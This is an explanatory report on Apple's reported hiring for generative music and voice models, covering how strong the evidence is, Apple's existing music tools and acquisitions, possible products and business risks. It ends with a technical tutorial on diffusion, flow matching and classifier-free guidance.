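# Apple's reported work on AI models that generate music and voices

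## What was reported in November 2026, and how strong is the evidence?

On 11 November 2026, the publication RuntimeWire reported that an Apple team called Computational Music Technologies was hiring in London to build generative models for music and voice synthesis. These models are neural networks trained on recordings, and they produce new sound, usually in response to a written description, lyrics or another piece of audio. The companies Suno and Udio offer services that make whole songs this way, and Google added a music generator to its Gemini assistant in February 2026, but Apple has announced no such product.

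RuntimeWire names as its source an Apple job advertisement, "Machine Learning Researcher - Apple Services Engineering - Generative Audio", with the role number 200693132-2114. It says the job concerns diffusion and flow-matching models, two closely related kinds of model that turn random noise into sound in steps. It also lists the job's research problems as voice, alignment, real-time streaming, artists' trust and attribution, which means estimating which training recordings contributed to a given output. Apple does not appear to have commented on the story, and no established outlet appears to have confirmed it independently, so the evidence consists of the advertisement and RuntimeWire's reading of it.

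### The basic terms

A microphone turns changes in air pressure into a line that rises and falls, called a waveform. A computer stores that line by measuring its height at regular instants, and the number of measurements per second is the sample rate. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) uses the example of MusicGen, an open music generator that Meta published in 2023. MusicGen's sample rate is 32,000, so a 30-second clip holds 960,000 measurements. Most current systems generate a much shorter description of the sound, which a decoder then turns into a waveform, and few produce the measurements one by one. MusicGen's description of a 30-second clip consists of 6,000 codes.

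A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. To train one, engineers feed it examples, measure how far its output is from the output they want, adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeat. Many audio networks only analyse audio; Apple's tools for developers, for example, find the key and beat of a song. A generative model learns what its training recordings tend to be like and then produces new examples of the same kind. Each result depends partly on a random draw, so the same request can give different results.

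Choosing existing songs is a different task from generating music, but headlines do not always distinguish the two. The Los Angeles Times' *Google and Apple bring AI music creation to mainstream consumers* (2026) covered two features that the companies announced in the same week of February. Google's feature generates new 30-second tracks, while Apple's Playlist Playground turns a written request into a playlist of 25 existing songs, with cover art and a description.

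Text-to-speech turns written words into spoken audio. In a common design, one network generates an intermediate picture of the sound, and another converts that picture into a waveform. Singing also needs a melody, which sets the pitch and length of each syllable.

Music software also uses stems and MIDI. A stem is the separate track of one instrument, voice or group within a mix, so a producer who has the stems can turn down the drums without affecting the singer. MIDI is a format for instructions that specify which note to play, when, how hard and for how long. It contains no recorded sound, and the same MIDI file can drive a piano or a synthesizer. Logic Pro, Apple's music production program, already has virtual musicians called Session Players that write drum, bass and keyboard parts. MusicRadar's *Apple has made a secret AI acquisition* points out that they produce MIDI, not audio. The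 models in RuntimeWire's report would differ by producing the sound itself.

### Recruiting, building and selling

The advertisement is good evidence that Apple is recruiting for research on models that generate music and voices, partial evidence that it is building such models, and weak evidence that it will sell a product based on them.

There is little to dispute in RuntimeWire's report about recruitment. It gives an exact job title and role number, and two Apple sources are consistent with it. In Apple's *Meet the Music Understanding framework* (2026), a video for software developers, the presenter comes from the "Computational Music Team", which is nearly the name RuntimeWire reported. Apple's *Senior Machine Learning Engineer* (2026), a London vacancy from June, places the group behind Apple Music's recommendations inside Apple Services Engineering. A machine-learning job on music is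 quite ordinary in that division and city. Apple may still fill the vacancy late, change it or withdraw it.

It is harder to tell whether Apple is already building generative models for music, because a job advertisement mostly describes future work. The named methods don't prove that Apple is building a song generator, since engineers can also use them to clean up noisy recordings. Apple listed experience with diffusion and flow matching among the preferred qualifications in another vacancy, for its Audio Algorithms team, which develops speech and audio processing for Apple's devices.

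The phrase "Generative Audio" in the job title is more telling, because it suggests work on models that produce sound. By contrast, Apple's vacancy for a *Machine Learning Researcher* in Apple Music's Music Intelligence group describes algorithms that "represent, retrieve, categorise and describe music" for recommendations. RuntimeWire's phrase "music and voice synthesis" also suggests generation. It would also be slightly odd for Apple to recruit a specialist in streaming and attribution for models that nobody had begun to try out. Some experimental work inside Apple is therefore likely, but its scale is unknown, because either a few researchers with a prototype or a large programme could have led to this one vacancy.

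Apple's job vacancies are only loosely linked to its product launches. Lautier's *Apple recrute déjà ses ingénieurs 6G pour les iPhone de 2030* describes an Apple vacancy for an engineer to help define modems for 6G, the next generation of mobile networks. Apple published its first 6G vacancies in 2021, but the industry expects the first technical specifications at the end of 2028 and no commercial network before 2030. On that schedule, customers would have nothing to use until at least nine years after the first advertisement.

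A closer comparison is Apple's job listing *Multimodal Generative Modeling Research Engineer*, in which Apple credits the hiring team with the core technology behind Genmoji and Image Playground, features that make custom emoji and pictures. This shows that Apple's research on generative models can lead to shipped products. But the listing is little evidence of how often that happens, because teams advertise their successes, and a team whose models never shipped would have no such features to mention.

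The spring of 2023 is a fairer test, because observers then had only the job listings to go on. Fortune (2023) reported at least a dozen Apple openings in machine learning and suggested that the company might be about to go deeper into generative AI. That was right about the general direction, as Apple announced Apple Intelligence, its set of generative features, in June 2024. But the listing Fortune quoted was a poor guide to the details, because it tied generative models to augmented and virtual reality, whereas Apple Intelligence came first to the iPhone, iPad and Mac. Features could be delayed even after Apple announced them. In February 2026 the Los Angeles Times, citing Bloomberg, wrote that some of the Siri improvements Apple had announced in 2024 might be delayed again.

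Two of the problems on RuntimeWire's list, real-time streaming and artists' trust, point somewhat towards a product. Real-time streaming matters to people who are listening or playing, and artists' trust matters most to a company that plans to offer them a model. A group that only wanted to publish papers could ignore both. But academic researchers also study attribution and streaming, and Apple mentions in the Music Intelligence vacancy that its researchers regularly publish at conferences. Before RuntimeWire's story, MusicRadar had rated Suno-style audio generation from Apple as possible but less likely than better editing tools. The advertisement is a reason to raise that estimate, but it isn't conclusive.

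### What "alignment" and "voice" might mean

Two words in RuntimeWire's list have more than one meaning, and the choice affects what the researcher would actually do.

"Alignment" can mean preference alignment, which is further training that moves a model towards outputs listeners prefer. Developers collect judgments on pairs of clips, or build a network that scores clips as listeners would, then adjust the generator to produce more of what scored well without straying too far from what it had learned. The word can also mean matching words to sound in time. A speech or singing model has to work out which stretch of audio belongs to which letter or syllable, and when it gets this wrong it skips words, repeats them or sings them off the beat.

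Preference alignment is the likelier reading, though not by a wide margin. Modrzejewski and colleagues treat it as a stage that can follow the main training of any type of generator, and they describe it as increasingly common in music systems. *JAM* (2025), a research paper on a small song generator that uses flow matching, has "aesthetic alignment" in its full title, in this sense. Preference alignment would also apply to everything the London team is said to work on, including instrumental music, while matching words to time only arises where there are words. The other reading is still plausible because the same list includes voice, and anyone who builds a voice model will face the timing problem, whatever the advertisement calls it.

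"Voice" is even more ambiguous, because "voice synthesis" covers both speech and singing. Research has tended to treat the two separately. Modrzejewski and colleagues exclude speech synthesis from their survey, as well as singing synthesis from a written score, unless the system also generates music. The team has "music" in its name, which suggests singing, but Apple also has an obvious use for speech in Siri. The word may well cover both, because one model can learn to do both, but RuntimeWire's wording does not establish this. If Apple means singing, the job points towards complete songs with vocals. If it means only speech, the researcher might work on assistants or narration, alongside separate work on instrumental music.

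### The AI agent as a comparison

About a week after RuntimeWire's report, Apple posted vacancies for another unannounced project, an AI agent, which is a program that carries out tasks on a computer for a person. There was more evidence for this project than for the one RuntimeWire reported. *Apple is working on AI agent for device control, apps, browsing*, a Bloomberg story published in The Straits Times, reported that Apple was looking for a senior engineering manager for a system that would write code, browse the web and control apps.

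Bloomberg had reported in November, before these listings appeared, that Apple was developing an agent. It reported that development was at an early stage, that Apple had considered introducing the service as soon as the end of 2027, and that John Ternus, the new chief executive, was pressing the head of software engineering to move faster. None of these details could have come from a job listing. The listings then added evidence in Apple's own words. An Apple spokesperson did not respond to a request for comment, which is not evidence for or against the report.

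Even without Bloomberg's reporting, the text of the agent vacancy is also stronger evidence than that of the London one. Apple wrote "We're building AI agents" and said that a team was already laying the foundation and that the new manager would "make it real". Engadget's *Job posting seemingly confirms Apple is working on its own AI agent* also quotes a line saying that the manager will own the "technical direction and delivery" of the agent platform. A company hiring someone to deliver a platform has gone further than one hiring a researcher to work on open problems, and the London job is for a "Machine Learning Researcher".

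Engadget still used "seemingly" in its headline. It had picked up the news from Bloomberg before turning to the listing. Ten articles about one job listing provide no more evidence than the listing itself, and larger outlets repeating RuntimeWire's story would not strengthen it unless they added a source. The agent story was stronger because Bloomberg had reported the project before Apple advertised the jobs.

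One can conclude that Apple is building the agent, that the work is at an early stage, and that people at Apple have had a date in mind, no earlier than the end of 2027, which could easily change. Apple stated in the listing that it is building the agent, but the stage and the date depend on Bloomberg's reporting. For music and voice, the comparable evidence is a vacancy that RuntimeWire describes in terms of research to be done, with no separate report of a project, a stage or a date.

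Continued hiring can even be evidence against a launch soon. NDTV's *Apple Working On Agents Who Can Do More Than ChatGPT*, an opinion column broadly favourable to Apple, says the company's search for staff raises the question of how much progress it has made on the agent. That doubt is stronger for the London job. The agent has the chief executive's attention and a team in place, and its earliest possible launch was about a year away when Apple advertised. A researcher who joins the music team in the coming months could spend more than a year on the models alone before Apple has to decide whether to release them.

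## What had Apple already built or bought, and where could a new model be used?

Apple's music software already uses machine learning to analyse recordings, rearrange them, split them into parts, and write notes for other software to play. None of the music features Apple has announced generates new music as audio.

### Analysing, rearranging and writing music

In June 2026 Apple introduced Music Understanding, a framework (ready-made code that developers can build into their apps) for analysing songs. An app passes it a recording and receives up to six kinds of measurement, always as numbers and labels. Apple's video for developers explains them. For rhythm, the framework returns the tempo and the time of every beat and bar. For structure, it returns the start and end of each section, such as a verse or chorus, and of the shorter segments and phrases inside it. Pace is how fast or energetic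 a passage feels, which can change while the tempo stays the same. Instrument activity is a value between 0 and 1 for how strongly the drums, the bass or the vocals are playing at each moment. The other two measurements are key and loudness. All the analysis happens on the user's device, so it works offline and the recording stays private. The framework's documentation, *Music Understanding*, lists support for the iPhone, iPad, Mac, Apple TV, Vision Pro and Apple Watch.

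AutoMix, which Apple added to Apple Music in 2025, works on existing recordings. Apple compares it to a DJ because it blends the end of one song into the start of the next without a gap. SlashGear's *iOS 27* (2026) reported that Apple planned to improve the transitions and bring the feature to the Apple TV and HomePod.

Logic Pro's Stem Splitter divides a finished song into stems. 杨 (2026), in *苹果收购 AI 音频编辑公司 Samplab*, dates it to 2024. Stem splitting is closer to generation, since the software has to estimate how each instrument would have sounded alone. But the tool is meant to recover sounds that are already in the mix, so an invented guitar part would be an error.

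Logic Pro's Session Players generate parts as MIDI notes rather than audio. A Session Player can specify a low E for the bass on the third beat, and a software instrument then produces the sound. A generative audio model would produce the note and its sound together, including the scrape of the string, the slide into the next note and the echo of the room. It could also make sounds for which Logic Pro has no instrument, such as a choir singing particular words.

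Producers would lose some control in exchange. They can move a single note in a MIDI part, but a generated recording is a finished waveform. Changing one note in it requires either a model that can redo a short passage or a tool that can edit notes inside a recording. This is one reason Apple's most recent music purchase may matter to a generative project, even though the seller was best known for editing.

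### Did the same team build the analysis tools?

RuntimeWire also reported that the team now hiring in London shipped Apple's music analysis tools. This is probably right, because it would be odd for Apple to have both a Computational Music Team, where the presenter of its video works, and an unrelated group called Computational Music Technologies.

The presenter in the video didn't say who wrote the framework, though, and Apple has several groups that apply machine learning to music. One, the Music ML team, handles recommendations in Apple Music. Another, the Music Creation Apps team, makes Logic Pro and GarageBand, Apple's simpler program for recording music. The Computational Music Team may therefore have written only part of the framework, or RuntimeWire may have inferred the connection from the similar names.

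If RuntimeWire is right, the team has a useful head start. Developers of a music generator need descriptions of their training recordings, and an analysis program can label the key, tempo and sections of a large collection without anyone listening to it. The program can also check whether a generated track matches the requested key and tempo. Apple has not said that it uses Music Understanding this way.

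Apple's researchers have also published work on making musical sound. *Controllable Music Production with Diffusion Models and Guidance Gradients* applies diffusion models to music, and *Mel Spectrogram Inversion with Stable Pitch* deals with turning a spectrogram, a picture of sound, into a waveform. The London vacancy would continue this line of research, although neither paper led to an announced music generator.

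### Samplab, Huxe and AI Music

Samplab was a small company in Zurich that made software for editing recorded music. Its main product could split a track into stems, detect and change chords, and alter one note inside a chord without changing the character of the instrument. In June 2026 Apple agreed to acquire "certain assets" and offer jobs to certain employees, according to a European Commission filing reported in International Business Times UK's *Apple Acquires Samplab's AI Audio App*. Samplab's service closed on 17 September, and the deal became public in October. Apple disclosed no price, number of employees or product plan. Samplab had at most ten staff, possibly just the two founders, according to 杨, who was relaying a report by AppleInsider.

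MusicRadar expects the purchase to improve Flex Pitch, a tool in Logic Pro that lets users change the pitch, timing and length of notes in a recording. Flex Pitch works only on material with one note at a time, such as a solo voice. Samplab's software did the same job on chords, so it would remove that limitation. It could also improve the stem separation and chord detection that Logic Pro already has. A song generator would be much further from what Samplab sold. MusicRadar's reasoning is persuasive, but it is still a guess about Apple's plans.

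Samplab also made Resynthesizer, which used an on-device model to turn a single recorded sound into a playable instrument, and TextToSample, whose name suggests that it made short sounds from written descriptions. Apple may therefore have hired people with some experience of generating audio. Short samples and loops for producers would be a more natural continuation of that work than complete songs with vocals.

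Huxe made personalised audio briefings from a user's emails, calendar and news feeds. Its founders had worked on NotebookLM, Google's research assistant, which can turn documents into a podcast-style conversation. According to Appleosophy, Apple obtained a non-exclusive licence to Huxe's intellectual property, which Huxe could also license to others, and the right to offer jobs to selected staff. Huxe had raised $4.6 million and closed in May 2026. The deal is evidence of Apple's interest in spoken audio, but it has no clear connection with music.

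These deals came to light because the European Union's Digital Markets Act requires the largest technology platforms to report certain acquisitions, even very small ones. Many such deals now involve AI. *Rise in Big Tech deal submissions shows prevalence of AI transactions* (Boyce, 2026) reported 36 notifications in a year, more than double the previous year's total, and the Commission remarked on how often the platforms hired staff from start-ups. Apple's hiring of a few audio specialists is therefore fairly ordinary and is weak evidence of a large programme.

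The earlier purchase of AI Music, a London company with about two dozen employees, looks more relevant at first. Bloomberg reported the acquisition in February 2022, in a story that Time also published, citing one unnamed person with knowledge of the deal. Apple declined to comment. The purchase very likely happened, because Bloomberg is a reliable source for this kind of report and AI Music had taken down its website.

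AI Music's technology was quite different from a diffusion model. It used royalty-free music to make soundtracks that changed to suit the listener's activity, such as the mood of a video game or the intensity of a workout. It seems to have worked mainly by reshaping existing recordings. The shared London location may suggest a connection, but there is no public evidence that AI Music's staff stayed at Apple or joined the team now hiring. The purchase shows that Apple was interested in adaptive soundtracks more than four years before the London vacancy, but it shows little about the present project.

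### Where Apple could use a generative model

Possible uses for a new model include music production, Apple Music, soundtracks for users' videos, and Siri, though these are inferences from Apple's products, purchases and job openings.

Apple is openly building AI features for Logic Pro and GarageBand. In *ML Software/Data Engineer Music Creation Apps*, an undated job advertisement, the team describes algorithms that help artists while "they maintain full creative control". Apple makes the same promise in *Senior ML Software Engineer* (2025), an advertisement for a job in California. Neither advertisement is direct evidence of a generator. The engineer in the undated one would support models for "music analysis and processing", which fits Stem Splitter or better note editing.

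A model for producers would have to work with songs that already exist. Someone who has recorded a singer and a drummer may want only a bass part, so the model would need to take the existing tracks as conditioning (the information that guides generation) and return one stem in the right key and in time. The producer would also want to replace two bars without changing the rest, and would need permission to release the result commercially. A Session Player could perhaps write the notes and an audio model could turn them into sound. This is technically plausible, since Google's open music model Magenta RealTime 2 already accepts MIDI alongside text and audio prompts, according to Dr. Web's *Googles KI-Musikmodell Magenta RealTime 2 wird zum echten Instrument*.

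**Apple Music.** Apple might use a new model in Apple Music, since the London vacancy is in the same division as the service's recommendations. This is weak evidence, because a team can supply technology to other parts of the company. The Final Cut Pro team, for example, has used Music Understanding in its video editor.

The least disruptive use would be a better AutoMix. When two songs have incompatible keys or tempos, a model could generate a few seconds of music to connect them. It would need to match both recordings closely and produce the passage before the first song ended. Apple might also need the rights holders' agreement to add new sound to their recordings. Background music for sleep or study would be easier to keep apart from artists' songs, but the model would have to generate long tracks that stay interesting without repeating. Complete songs with vocals would be the hardest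 to generate and would compete most directly with the artists on the service, which already has labels for AI-made material. There is no evidence that Apple plans to offer any of these.

**Soundtracks for users' videos.** Apple already has software that fits video to music. Final Cut Pro for iPad can arrange clips to follow a song's rhythm, pace and structure. The sample app that Apple published with Music Understanding divides 60 by a section's pace to set the length of each clip in seconds, so a section with a pace of 30 gets two-second clips. With a music generator, Apple could reverse this process. The user would edit the video first, and the model would produce music of exactly the right length, with changes at the cuts.

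MacRumors' *Apple Acquires AI Music Startup That Can Generate Dynamic Soundtracks* (2022) noted that the Photos app uses royalty-free music for slideshows, and suggested generating music to match the mood. It also proposed songs that follow a user's heart rate in Fitness+, Apple's exercise service, though a model would have to change the music as it played.

A slideshow is easier to make music for. The music can be instrumental, it often lasts less than a minute, it plays behind something else, and the user can wait a few seconds for it. The main requirement is legal, because people post their videos online and need to know that nobody will claim the music. Mendes (2026), in *Adobe Firefly’s music, voiceover, and sound effects generation tools now generally available*, reported a survey of video creators, musicians and marketers by Adobe and Berklee College of Music. Of the respondents, 32.7%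 used AI-generated music in their videos, and 43.2% named legal and copyright risk as the main barrier to using music at all. The demand seems real, though the exact figures deserve some caution because Adobe sells a product that addresses this worry.

**Siri.** Apple clearly needs generated speech for Siri and has already given it new voices, but it seems to have people outside the London team for this work. Apple's *Staff Machine Learning Engineer, Siri Runtime Systems and Interaction* (2026), a September vacancy in Zürich, is for someone to lead work on "realistic, expressive synthetic speech" within a Siri team. An assistant's voice has to be clear, start quickly and stay consistent between sentences, and it needs no melody or accompaniment. The London team might contribute methods, especially if its "voice synthesis" includes speech, but Siri alone would be a strange reason to recruit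 through a music team.

Soundtracks for videos look like the easiest use to launch, while Apple's hiring gives the most evidence for tools inside Logic Pro. Apple could present the model in both cases as help for people making something of their own. The same model could also serve both uses, since an instrumental generator that follows a requested key, length and structure would be useful for either.

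### The business case

Apple's competitors have already released products for several of these uses. Suno's customers need no musical training. Google's Gemini accepts photos and video as well as text, so users can ask it for a soundtrack to a short clip. The Los Angeles Times reported that free Gemini users could make 10 tracks a day and paying users between 20 and 100. In August 2026 Adobe made its music, speech and sound-effects generators generally available in Firefly, its set of generative tools. Adobe describes the music as fully licensed.

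Adobe is probably Apple's most important competitor here. It sells video software that competes with Final Cut Pro, which Apple now sells with Logic Pro in a subscription bundle called Creator Studio. A subscriber who can get a safe soundtrack from Adobe has one more reason to do the whole edit there. A soundtrack tool would therefore protect a business Apple already has, unlike a song generator such as Suno's, which would be a new business for the company. Apple faces less pressure in music production, where MusicRadar found that none of the mainstream programs had yet embraced generative AI, which remains controversial among musicians.

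Apple also has more to lose than a start-up does. Wallpaper's *Apple Music’s new space for radio, live music and events* puts Apple Music at roughly 95 to 100 million users, and the service would be worth little to them without the major record companies' catalogues. Universal, Warner and Sony sued Suno and Udio's developer in 2024. Some of them have since made agreements with the two services, but the lawsuits showed how strongly they would object to a model trained without permission. A dispute over one feature in Logic Pro could make Apple's negotiations with them over the whole streaming service more difficult.

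Apple could still release a music generator despite this dependence. Google launched one, although YouTube also relies on music companies. Mint's *Google and Apple turn to AI music tools to deepen consumer engagement* reported that Google said it trained the model on music it may use under its terms of service, its partner agreements and the law. Apple's contracts with record companies could be an advantage, because it already has people who negotiate with them. But agreements to stream songs don't necessarily allow Apple to train a model on them, so it might have to negotiate for that separately.

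A music generator could also lose Apple some of its goodwill among artists, which is harder to price. In 2024 Apple released an iPad advertisement in which a giant press crushed musical instruments and other creative tools. It later withdrew the film and apologised, according to MusicRadar's *How Fred Again helped Apple Music to generate its new visual identity*. A product that replaces session musicians could cause more offence than the advertisement did. Apple has also spent money on building goodwill among musicians, including on a new Los Angeles studio that more than 300 artists had visited by the time of Wallpaper's article. A tool that generates a missing part for a songwriter would put less of this goodwill at risk than one that makes finished songs.

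Apple could also obtain a model from someone else. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced a multi-year collaboration that made Google's Gemini models the basis for Apple's next general-purpose models. The announcement concerned Siri and Apple Intelligence, not music, but Google also has music models. Google's *Magenta RealTime 2* describes a model that runs on Apple's chips through MLX, Apple's machine-learning software. The larger version has 2.4 billion parameters and needs a fairly powerful MacBook, while the smaller one has 230 million and runs even on a MacBook Air.

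A licence from Google would save time and give Apple a model that Google has already tested with users. Apple still has several reasons to prefer its own model. It could choose the training recordings and show record companies exactly what it had used. It could also design the model for the iPhone, which has less memory than most Macs, and avoid depending for music features on Google, whose YouTube Music competes with Apple Music. The London vacancy fits a plan to build a model, but it also fits a mixed approach, because Apple would need the same kind of researchers to adapt and evaluate another company's model.

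Apple's annual report is no help in estimating the project's size, because it gives one total for research and development across the company, without separate figures for music, audio or individual teams. The opinion column in NDTV says that Apple has spent "a fraction on AI research" compared with other large technology companies, but even an exact figure for AI would not show how much went to this project. Bloomberg likewise reported total deal payments of $33 million in Apple's 2021 financial year and $1.5 billion the year before, but gave no price for AI Music.

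The project need not be expensive by Apple's standards. A music model the size of Magenta RealTime 2 is far smaller than the largest language models, and a small team could work on one for years without noticeably changing Apple's total spending. Licences for training recordings might well cost more than the computing, but Apple has disclosed nothing about either.

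## How do diffusion and flow matching make sound from noise?

Diffusion and flow matching, the two methods named in RuntimeWire's report, both turn random noise into music in steps. In most current systems, these steps turn the noise into a latent, a compressed description of a recording, and a decoder then turns the latent into sound.

### Compressing a song

A three-minute stereo song measured 44,100 times a second holds 15,876,000 values across its two channels. A latent with 25 frames a second and 64 numbers per frame would describe the same song in 288,000 numbers, about 55 times fewer, so a generator that works on latents has far less to produce.

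Latents come from an autoencoder, a pair of networks that engineers train together. The encoder turns a waveform into a latent, the decoder turns the latent back into a waveform, and training adjusts both until the output is close to the original. The latent is too small to hold every detail, so the encoder learns to keep what matters most for rebuilding recordings like those in its training set. The engineers then leave the autoencoder unchanged, convert all their recordings into latents and train the generator on those.

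The figures above are close to those of a real system. *ACE-Step 1.5* (Gong, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes an open song generator whose latent also has 64 numbers per frame and 25 frames a second, though it encodes stereo sound at 48,000 measurements a second. Stability AI's Stable Audio 3, which makes instrumental music and sound effects, uses fewer but larger frames. *Stable Audio 3* (Evans, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reports 256 numbers per frame and about 10.8 frames a second. The waveform has only 32 times as many numbers as this latent, but a three-minute song takes 1,938 frames instead of 4,500. The number of frames matters more for speed because most of these generators are transformers, networks that compare every frame with every other. Cutting the frames by more than half therefore removes about four fifths of the comparisons.

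Modrzejewski and colleagues note that heavy compression tends to damage high frequencies, the stereo image and phase (the exact timing of the peaks in a sound wave). Cymbals and sharp attacks are likely to degrade first. A better generator cannot make up for a poor decoder, because all of its output passes through the decoder.

Keeping more detail can still make the music worse. Tal, Kreuk and Adi (2025), in *Auto-Regressive vs Flow-Matching*, trained autoencoders at 25, 50 and 100 frames a second. The 100-frame autoencoder rebuilt recordings much more accurately, but generators trained on 25 frames produced better results. The generators were scored by Fréchet Audio Distance, which measures how far the overall statistics of generated clips are from those of real ones, so lower is better. The flow-matching model scored 0.42 at 25 frames a second and 0.68 at 100. Sequence length explains only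 part of the gap. A 40-second clip at 25 frames a second has as many frames as a 10-second clip at 100, but the 40-second clips still scored better, at 0.51.

Developers therefore design latents to be easy to generate as well as accurate. Stable Audio 3 uses the autoencoder from *SAME* (Parker, Evans and colleagues, 2026). During training, simple additional networks must extract musical information from the latent, such as which of the twelve pitch classes are sounding. A small diffusion model also trains alongside the autoencoder, and its errors push the encoder towards latents that such a model can learn.

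The decoder's size can be a problem on a phone or laptop. The large version of this autoencoder has 852 million parameters, more than the 459 million of the smallest Stable Audio 3 generator. A small version with 108 million runs on an ordinary processor, but *SAGE* (2026), which proposes a more compact design, notes that this version loses some fidelity in exchange for speed. Apple would face the same choice between fidelity and speed if it wanted to run a music model on the iPhone.

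### Diffusion

To train a diffusion model, engineers take the latent h of a real recording and draw noise e, which has one random value for every number in the latent. Each value comes from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then mix the two:

xₜ = aₜh + sₜe

Here t is the noise level and has nothing to do with the position in the song. As t rises, aₜ shrinks and sₜ grows, so xₜ goes from an almost clean latent to almost pure noise. The network receives xₜ, t and the conditioning c, such as a text prompt, and outputs a prediction ê of the noise. Training reduces this error:

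loss = average of ‖e − ê(xₜ, t, c)‖²

The double bars and the square stand for the sum of the squared differences between the true noise and the prediction. The formula averages this sum over many recordings, draws of noise and noise levels.

A network that can predict the noise can also estimate the clean latent by subtracting the predicted noise and rescaling, which gives (xₜ − sₜê) / aₜ. This estimate is good when there is little noise but poor when there is a lot, because many different recordings could then have led to the same xₜ. The prediction with the smallest squared error is an average over all of them, which does not itself correspond to a realistic song.

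Generation takes many steps. The program starts from pure noise, uses the network's prediction to remove a little of it, and runs the network again on the slightly cleaner result. Heavy noise hides all but the broad features of the music, so the early steps mostly determine the overall structure and the later ones add detail.

Each step updates the whole piece at once, so a ten-second clip and a five-minute song can take the same number of steps, but each step takes more computation for the song.

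### Flow matching

Flow matching replaces the noise schedule with a straight line from the noise to the recording:

yₜ = (1 − t)e + th

At t = 0 this is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the clean latent. (Diffusion's t usually runs the other way, and so does the t in some flow-matching papers, including the one on Stable Audio 3.) Along this line yₜ changes at a constant rate, h − e, which is its velocity. The network learns to predict that velocity from a point on the line:

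loss = average of ‖v(yₜ, t, c) − (h − e)‖²

To generate sound, the program starts with new noise. It uses the network to predict the velocity, v, moves the values a short distance in that direction, and repeats these two steps. With N equal steps, each one adds v/N to the values. This is Euler's method, the simplest way to follow a velocity.

*STEMPHONIC* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an Adobe model that generates several matching stems together, each 32 seconds long. Each stem's latent has 394 frames of 64 numbers, or 25,216 numbers in all. At each of 32 Euler steps, a transformer with about a billion parameters outputs a velocity for each number.

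Diffusion and flow matching both learn from recordings mixed with noise and minimise a squared error, and they can use the same autoencoder and transformer. They differ in the path from noise to data and in the quantity that the network outputs, but each method's prediction can be converted into the other's. On the straight line, the velocity h − e equals (yₜ − e) / t, so a prediction of the noise e at a given point also gives the velocity. Tal and colleagues note that improvements to one method, such as a better way of taking the steps, may carry over to the other.

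Researchers also use the names loosely. *MusicLayout* (2026) lists Stable Audio 3 as its "diffusion-only" comparison, although Stability AI trained that model with flow matching. So an employer that asks for both methods, as Apple reportedly does, is probably describing a single line of work.

### An example with one number

The method is easier to follow when the latent is a single number. Suppose each recording's latent is +1 or −1, with equal probability, and the noise is one draw from the standard normal distribution.

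On any one training line, the velocity h − e is the same as (h − yₜ) / (1 − t), the distance still to go divided by the time left. The network doesn't receive h, so its best prediction uses the average of the values h could have, weighted by how likely each is given y. In this example one can calculate that average exactly. It is tanh(ty / (1 − t)²), where tanh is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to +1. A perfectly trained network would therefore output:

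v(y, t) = (tanh(ty / (1 − t)²) − y) / (1 − t)

Suppose the random draw is 0.5. At t = 0 it carries no information about the data, so the average is 0 and the velocity is −0.5. One full step goes from 0.5 to 0, which is not a data value at all. Four equal steps do much better:

| Time t | Current value y | Average of the possible data values | Velocity | Next value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.000 | −0.500 | 0.375 |
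| 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.165 | −0.280 | 0.305 |
| 0.5 | 0.305 | 0.544 | 0.478 | 0.425 |
| 0.75 | 0.425 | 1.000 | 2.301 | 1.000 |

The value first drifts towards 0, because −1 is still almost as likely as +1. By the halfway point a positive value is good evidence for +1, so the velocity changes sign. With two steps the value would have ended at 0.46, and with three at 0.94. A starting draw of −0.5 would have mirrored the path and ended at −1, so the random draw determines which of the two results comes out.

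The method needs several steps because the training lines cross, even though each one is straight. Among the training pairs that start at 0.5, half go to +1 with a velocity of 0.5 and half go to −1 with a velocity of −1.5. The network receives the same input in both cases, so it learns the average velocity, −0.5, which matches neither line. This average changes as the value moves, so the network follows a curved path, and only short steps stay close to it.

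The same thing happens with real music. When Evans and colleagues trained a network with a squared-error loss to jump straight to the end of the path, its outputs drifted towards the average and lacked fine detail.

One remedy is to choose the pairs more carefully. If every positive draw went to +1 and every negative draw to −1, no lines would cross, the velocity at 0.5 would be exactly 0.5, and a single step would land on +1. Evans and colleagues approximate this by reassigning the noise within each batch of training examples so that each recording gets a draw relatively close to it. This makes the learned paths straighter, but it can't remove every crossing, and their model still takes 50 to 100 steps after this stage of training. Reflow goes further by running a trained model, recording which noise led to which result, and training again on those pairs.

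Most fast systems also use distillation, which trains a model to do in a few steps what took many. After distillation, Stable Audio 3 and ACE-Step 1.5 both need only 8 steps.

### How text guides the result

A text encoder, a network already trained on language, turns the user's prompt into a list of vectors so that the generator can make music that matches it. Each vector is a row of numbers that represents part of the text. Stable Audio 3 uses 256 vectors with 768 numbers each. Inside the generator, a mechanism called cross-attention calculates how relevant each vector is to each frame of the music. It then adds a mixture of the vectors, weighted by relevance, to the generator's description of that frame. The word "drums" can therefore affect some frames more than others. The requested duration also enters through cross-attention, as well as through a second route that adjusts every layer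 of the generator.

The generator learns how the words in a prompt relate to sound from the descriptions attached to its training recordings, so it is hard to request a quality that no description mentions. Evans and colleagues built their training prompts from catalogue fields such as genre, mood, tempo and instruments. They varied which fields appeared and in what order so that the model would handle both short and detailed requests.

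On its own, text often has too weak an effect, and most systems strengthen it with classifier-free guidance. During training, the engineers remove the prompt from some examples at random, 10% of the time in Stable Audio 3 and a third of the time in the Adobe model. The same network thus learns to generate both with and without a prompt. At each step of generation, the program runs it both ways and exaggerates the difference:

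guided velocity = v(y, t, ∅) + w [v(y, t, c) − v(y, t, ∅)]

The symbol ∅ stands for the missing prompt, and w is the guidance scale. When w is 1, the formula gives the ordinary prediction with the prompt. Higher values push the result further from what the model would have made without the prompt.

In the one-number example, suppose the prompt asks for +1. At the start, y is 0.5, and the velocity is 0.5 with the prompt and −0.5 without it. A scale of 3 gives −0.5 + 3 × 1 = 2.5, so the value moves towards +1 five times as fast. In four steps it goes through 1.125, 1.44 and 1.23, well outside the range of the data, before it reaches the correct value of 1.00.

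Guidance makes results follow the prompt more closely but reduces their variety, so developers have to choose the guidance scale by experiment. Wu and colleagues use a scale of 3.0 and switch guidance off for the first and last few steps. Stable Audio 3 uses a scale of 7 before distillation.

Guidance also doubles the computation because each step runs the network twice, so fifty guided steps take 100 runs. Stability AI avoids this in the released version by training the distilled model to imitate guided results directly, so it needs only 8 runs. That reduction could make a feature practical on a phone or laptop.

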